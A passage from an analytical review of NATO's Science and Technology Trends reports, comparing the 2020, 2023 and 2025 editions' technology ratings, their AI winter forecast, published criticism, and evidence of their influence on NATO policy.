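| Biotechnology | Bioinformatics | 6 → 7–8 | 2025 → 2025–2030 |
| Biotechnology | Synthetic biology (2023: bioengineering and genetics) | 6 → 5–6 | 2025 → 2030–2035 |
| Space | Platforms | 6 → 9 | 2025 → 2022–2025 |
| Space | Sensors | 3 → 7–8 | 2035 → 2022–2025 |
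| Hypersonics | Vehicles and propulsion | 5 → 5–6 | 2025 → 2030–2035 |
| Hypersonics | Countermeasures | 3 → 3–4 | 2030 → 2030–2035 |
| Materials | Novel materials | 2 → 3–4 | 2040 → 2030–2035 |
| Materials | Additive manufacturing | 7 → 5–6 | 2025 → 2025–2030 |

The 2023–2043 report pushed back its horizon for hypersonic vehicles by five to ten years. If the horizon means full maturity, the new date fits the American Dark Eagle missile better than the old one did.

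Space sensors moved ten years the other way, and their TRL rose by at least four steps. Three years of research can hardly explain this. The survey's respondents probably took the label to mean sensors already in orbit, while the 2020 report had rated future ones. Reding and colleagues also point out that commercial satellite images had just proved valuable to Ukraine.

The impact rating for quantum sensors rose from moderate to high, closer to the large effects predicted in the 2020 text. Quantum computing fell from revolutionary to high. In biotechnology, cognitive enhancement became a separate entry with a revolutionary impact and a horizon of 2035 or later. Reding and colleagues add that people often overstate how mature biotechnology is.

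The 2023–2043 report revised the assessment of data, which affects the "decision advantage" at the centre of the 2020 report. The nearest equivalent to the 2020 report's advanced decision-making is now rated high rather than revolutionary, and its horizon is 2030–2035 rather than 2025.

The two new areas have nine focus areas, all with a high impact. Directed-energy weapons have a horizon of 2030–2035. Antennas and microelectronics are already at TRL 9, the top of the scale, which makes them odd entries in a list of emerging technologies.

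### The forecast of an AI winter

An AI winter is a period in which interest and investment in AI fall sharply after disappointed expectations. In the appendix on AI, Reding and colleagues forecast that the next one may come "in 5-10 years", or between 2028 and 2033 counting from publication. They had just stopped rating public attention, so they had no measure of their own for the decline they were predicting.

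The report's reasoning is hard to follow because it attributes a possible AI winter to "the application of divergence methods", a term it does not define. The surrounding passages suggest a simpler argument. As more people use AI, it becomes more obvious that it is brittle, that attackers can deceive it, and that its reasoning is opaque. Users who expected more then lose confidence, and funding falls.

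Reding and colleagues cite the 2020 report as their source, without a page number. The AI chapter in that report's main text has no such forecast. In it, Reding and Eaton described heavy investment by business and governments, and quoted an estimate that AI would contribute $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. However, they rated public attention to applied AI as "expectation", the stage before disillusionment on their scale, so a reader could infer that disappointment was coming, but not when.

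By late 2026 there was no sign of an AI winter. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. More than a billion people were using AI. In October, Fortune reported, Anthropic filed to go public, which companies rarely do when investors are losing interest in their industry.

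This counts against the reasoning more than the forecast. The weaknesses that Reding and colleagues listed remained, and many more people had seen them, yet customers spent more. But the period they named does not begin until 2028. Strong revenue in 2026 does not guarantee strong revenue in 2030, because it raises expectations, and a winter begins when expectations are high. Investment could still collapse before the end of 2033 for a reason the report does not consider, such as companies building more data centres than their customers will pay for.

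## The 2025–2045 report, the critics and the effect on NATO policy

The STO released the next edition, *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, on 9 April 2025. Jordan Sweeney heads its list of nine contributors, which does not include Dale Reding, who was first author on the two previous editions.

The earlier editions rated technologies one at a time. Sweeney and colleagues instead describe six "macro trends", broad developments in which technology, politics and the economy affect one another.

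| Macro trend | What the authors expect |
|---|---|
| Evolving competition areas | States will compete more in space and cyberspace, and through sabotage, influence and economic pressure |
| Race for AI and quantum superiority | Rivalry between the leading powers will intensify, with skilled people and good data in short supply |
| Biotechnology revolution | Synthetic biology, the re-engineering of organisms, will transform medicine and farming and make biological weapons easier to produce |
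| Resource divide | Climate change and demand for scarce minerals will widen the gap between richer and poorer countries |
| Fragmenting public trust | AI-generated falsehoods will further weaken trust in governments, institutions and science |
| Technology integration and dependencies | Armed forces will rely more on private companies, and unequal technology will make it harder for allies to fight together |

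The report is mainly for senior leaders, and each chapter ends with choices they could make. A second volume, with recommendations on equipping NATO for future warfare, is classified.

Some subjects nearly disappeared in the reorganisation. Hypersonics had its own heading in 2020 and 2023, but in 2025 it comes up only in connection with space travel. The word "drone" does not appear in any chapter, although the war in Ukraine was by then in its fourth year.

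### The race for AI and quantum superiority

Sweeney and colleagues pair AI with quantum technology because they expect both to disrupt many industries in ways that are hard to foresee. Armed forces already use AI to gather intelligence, defend computer networks and support planning, but quantum computers are not in wide use, partly because users must formulate a problem carefully before the machine offers any advantage.

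The 2025–2045 report cites experts who expect reliable quantum computing by 2029, whereas the 2023 edition gave a horizon of 2035 or later. The newer report neither explains the difference nor defines "reliable". Both dates could be right, because a machine that solves a few problems dependably could arrive years before a mature military system.

Much of the chapter compares the United States with China. In 2021 the United States spent a total of $806 billion on research and development, and China spent $668 billion. In 2009, American spending had been more than twice China's. Sweeney and colleagues write that American institutions still attract the vast majority of AI talent. But they also say, without giving a source, that between 2019 and 2023 China overtook the United States in highly cited papers in five AI research areas where the Americans had historically led, including machine learning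 and natural language processing.

The 2025–2045 report mainly advises like-minded nations to pool their resources, which it calls "the only way for Allies to be ahead". Its evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. It describes the United States, itself an ally, as the world leader in AI. In all four areas of quantum technology that it measures, European Union countries employ more of the top researchers than China does.

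The 2025–2045 report covers generative AI and large language models, which the 2023 appendix on AI had overlooked. Sweeney and colleagues expect generative AI to transform how researchers work, and the mathematical results of late 2026 support that expectation. They devote one sentence to artificial general intelligence (AGI), writing that its effects would be even more revolutionary if anyone develops it, and give no date or probability. The report omits the 2023 forecast of an AI winter.

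### Fragmenting public trust

Sweeney and colleagues write that trust in science, institutions and governments is falling in many regions, and that technology mainly speeds up the decline. They fear that distrust could make it harder for NATO to find partners and for its members to recruit soldiers. Language models can cheaply write persuasive propaganda that needs little human editing. Sweeney and colleagues also cite analysts who found that software had generated a significant share of the posts about NATO on Russian-language social media.

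The chapter is most useful on remedies that backfire. In one study, warning banners about misinformation made readers distrust accurate information as well. Other studies found that people who searched online to check a false story became more likely to believe it, although media literacy courses often recommend such searches. For the near term, Sweeney and colleagues recommend regulation, better education, and "pre-bunking" (warning people about a false story before they encounter it). They think AI tools may help later, but report that experts cannot predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more from them.

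Unlike the 2023 edition, the 2025–2045 report has evidence that machine-written text can be persuasive, but no evidence that such text has lowered trust in any country. Its example of the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that the cause may also run the other way, since people's politics and existing trust in government affected whether they trusted the vaccines.

### Fewer forecasts to test

The report describes its method in about half a page. Sweeney and colleagues scanned the STO's research programmes and Technology Watch Cards, surveyed its network of experts several times, and held two workshops in 2024, one of them for "young voices". Staff and AI tools also analysed national strategies, foresight studies and think-tank reports. The report omits how many experts answered, what they were asked, and what the AI tools did. The 2023 edition at least included a response rate and the answers for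 each technology.

The public volume gives no technology readiness levels or time horizons for individual technologies. Its only ratings are charts of survey answers, which place each macro trend on a 0 to 10 scale of impact on NATO and on a timeline to "full maturity" between 2025 and 2045. Maturity has a fairly clear meaning for a radar but is hard to interpret for a resource divide or public distrust.

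The written judgements are no easier to test. One is that future technology will both solve the tensions over resources and accelerate them, so almost any outcome would confirm it. Another is that synthetic biology will have a revolutionary impact within twenty years. The 2023 edition gave bioengineering and genetics a horizon of 2030–2035, so readers could check that forecast ten years sooner.

The numbers mostly come from other organisations, such as an estimate that the biotechnology economy could exceed $20 trillion by 2030, so checking them would test those organisations more than the STO. At least one figure looks wrong. The United States and the European Union hold 90% of the world's biotechnology patents according to a highlighted statistic, and China holds 10% according to the text, which would leave none for Japan or Britain.

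The change is defensible, because the old tables were more precise than the evidence justified. Still, readers could use them to find errors, such as the early date for hypersonic weapons, and to see where the STO had changed its assessments. The classified volume may contain similar ratings, but outsiders cannot check them.

### Criticism in The Defence Horizon Journal

*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, criticises this edition as technocratic, centred on the West and deterministic about technology. It also argues that the report gives too little attention to ethics and radical change, and does not explain its method clearly.

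The article has its own weaknesses. It dates the report to 2023 and cites a paper on quantum computing in India for a sentence about scenario planning. The author acknowledges using GPT-4o to help structure the text and refine its language. All but one of the article's references to the report are to the executive summary, and several of the criticisms are weaker when checked against the full chapters.

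"Technocratic" better describes the earlier editions, which arranged nearly everything by technology. The complaint about a Western viewpoint has more substance. The author objects that the report treats AI and quantum innovation as a contest between the United States and China and leaves out India's $1.2 billion quantum programme. Sweeney and colleagues discuss Indian biofuels and bio-manufacturing but never mention India in the chapter on AI and quantum technology. Elsewhere, poorer regions appear mostly as places where great powers compete for influence or where climate change does the most damage.

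The article is only partly right about ethics. It says the report neglects global inequality, but Sweeney and colleagues devote much of a chapter to it. They also discuss the privacy of biological data and the unknown long-term effects of neural implants on soldiers, but they never mention informed consent, a serious omission when a soldier's commander might be the one proposing the implant. The article overlooks a larger gap, on lethal autonomous weapons. The 2023 edition discussed the lack of international agreement on them, but the 2025 text says little more than that allied militaries require a human "in the loop".

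The author bases the charge of determinism, the idea that technology develops by itself and society merely adapts, on only the first half of a sentence, which states that "critical technology areas will shape the future of geopolitical competition". In the second half, the report states that geopolitical competition will in turn drive technology, which is the opposite of determinism. The author also claims that the report overlooks the need for specialised training in quantum computing, but finding and training talent is one of the chapter's three key judgements. The charge of determinism is fairer when applied to the earlier editions, because their single horizon does not account for how much governments decide to spend.

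The article's fourth charge, that the report should have considered shocks such as the emergence of artificial superintelligence, is mostly fair. Sweeney and colleagues do mention some drastic possibilities, including home-made biological weapons and an internet split into separate national networks. They also advise leaders to think through several possible futures, but they don't set out any scenarios of their own. The 2020 and 2023 editions included Conjecture Cards, and the 2023 edition also drew on a four-scenario exercise, although neither treated AGI very seriously.

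The article is right that the method is opaque, and the 2025 edition is clearly less transparent than the others. Reding and his colleagues had at least described their sources at length. The article recommends the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and may revise their views after seeing the group's answers. Publishing the survey questions and the number of replies would be a simpler improvement.

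### Favourable assessments

Benoit d'Aboville, France's ambassador to NATO from 2000 to 2005, called the 2020 report "a good starting point" for a complicated political debate. In *NATO: political choices for disruptive technologies*, he picked out autonomy, space, hypersonics and quantum technology, partly because many allies already treated them as national priorities. He did not include data or AI, although Reding and Eaton expected the greatest disruption from those two fields together with autonomy.

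D'Aboville mostly summarises the report and does not examine its method. He does use it to ask whether hypersonic weapons undermine existing missile defences and leave too little time for decisions about deterrence. He thinks the allies will have to debate this political question sooner or later.

Lindley-French praised the 2023 edition, but he was directing a conference supported by NATO, so his praise carries less weight than an independent review would.

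### The official list of technologies

One way to look for any influence the reports had on policy is to compare their dates with those of the official list of EDTs. Defence ministers approved the first seven areas in October 2019. NATO's leaders agreed a roadmap for them that December, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*, which includes a timeline of later changes.

| Date | Official list | Trends reports |
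|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | Data, AI, autonomy, quantum, biotechnology, hypersonics, space | – |
| March 2020 | – | The same seven, plus materials |
| February 2022 | Adds novel materials and manufacturing, and energy and propulsion | – |
| February 2023 | Adds next-generation communications networks; drops data | – |
| March 2023 | – | Keeps data; adds energy and propulsion, and electronics and electromagnetics |
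| April 2025 | – | Six macro trends replace the technology areas |

So the 2020 report largely followed policy. The best evidence that it also influenced policy is materials, which the STO added two years before the ministers did. The ministers added it in February 2022, when they endorsed NATO's first annual report on innovation and EDTs. But at the same meeting they added energy and propulsion, which had no heading in the 2020 report. Participants in the STO's 2018 workshops had named energy and "assured connectivity" among their ten technologies, so the STO's experts may have anticipated the ministers' later additions in both areas. That doesn't show that the ministers got either idea from them.

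The ministers dropped data because other NATO work, such as its digital transformation, already covered it well enough. NATO still calls data a key enabler for all the other technologies. The decision came a month before the 2023 trends report, probably too late to reorganise the report's ten areas. NATO's own announcement *NATO releases first ever quantum strategy*, about a strategy that foreign ministers approved in November 2023, still listed "data and computing" as a priority.

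NATO never added electronics and electromagnetics to its official list. A list from Allied Command Transformation, the command responsible for adapting the alliance's forces, has nine areas and does not include it. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, also lists nine. Only one of the STO's two additions therefore reached the official list, and neither case shows that the ministers were following its reports.

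### Evidence of use in NATO's strategies

The clearest documented use of a trends report is the STO's own table-top exercise of February 2021, which was built on the 2020 edition. Policy-makers worked with the forecasts during the exercise, but there is no record of what they did with them afterwards.

In the same month, defence ministers endorsed NATO's overall strategy for EDTs, which focused on the seven areas of the 2019 roadmap rather than the eight in the STO's report. Ministers could also draw on advice from a group of 12 outside experts, which the Secretary General had appointed in July 2020. The group proposed a network of innovation centres and new ways to finance start-ups. NATO's timeline of its technology policy includes the group's annual reports but not the 2020 or 2023 trends reports.

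NATO's first AI strategy followed in October 2021. It set out six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence:

- lawfulness;
- responsibility and accountability;
- explainability and traceability;
- reliability;
- governability;
- bias mitigation.

Reding and Eaton had also worried about explainability and reliability, but so had most people who wrote about military AI. The July 2024 revision of the strategy took account of generative AI, but the 2023 report is unlikely to have been the source, given its gap on the subject. The evidence that the strategy influenced the reports is firmer, because Sweeney and colleagues cite the revised AI strategy as an example of how to promote responsible use.

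The evidence on quantum technology is similar. The public text of NATO's 2023 quantum strategy calls the technology's implications "potentially revolutionary and disruptive", a phrase that could have come from a trends report or almost any other source on the subject. On 30 July 2026 the allies approved a roadmap for carrying out the strategy, and NATO published a summary on 29 September, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO unveils quantum roadmap reshaping defence with AI, space breakthroughs* (2026). The roadmap covers priority uses, testing, common standards, protection and training. In 2025 Sweeney and colleagues had called for more cooperation on quantum technology, but the allies' main forum for it, the Transatlantic Quantum Community, had existed since 2024.

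The link to communications is weaker still. Defence ministers endorsed NATO's first strategy for next-generation networks in June 2026, and a public summary followed on 18 November. The strategy covers 5G and 6G, satellite and optical links, and digital radio, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO publishes first Alliance-wide strategy for next-generation communication networks* (2026). It also commits allies to move faster to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. A roadmap is under way, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO accelerates adoption of 5G, 6G to counter cyber and hybrid threats* (2026). The 2020 report rated communications as a focus area within data, but 5G and 6G do not appear in the 2025 chapters.

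Neither NATO's overview of these strategies nor the press coverage of the two 2026 documents credits a trends report. This is only weak evidence against influence, since summaries rarely list their sources. One strategy, NATO's *Digital Transformation Implementation Strategy*, does describe the work as "informed by NATO's Horizon Scanning". But it names no report, and the STO is not the only part of NATO that does horizon scanning. The Digital Policy Committee oversees a separate foresight framework for digital technology, with its own AI-assisted software.

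Allied Command Transformation has a closer connection with the series. It supported the research for the 2025 edition, and Sweeney and colleagues cite the summary of its first Allied foresight conference. The command therefore contributed to the report and may also have used it in its own foresight work, though its contribution does not prove this.

Dates can also rule out influence. At their summit in The Hague in 2025, two months after the latest edition appeared, NATO's leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into service within 24 months. NATO traces the plan to an annual report on EDTs from July 2024, before that edition came out.

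In 2026 NATO leaders announced a programme to invest more than $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over five years. The STO had warned early about drone swarms. NATO attributes the programme to the decisive role of drones on the battlefield, which the war in Ukraine had made clear even to people who had not read the trends reports.

The series may have had more influence through channels outsiders cannot see, such as the OCS's unpublished advice and the classified volume of the 2025 edition.
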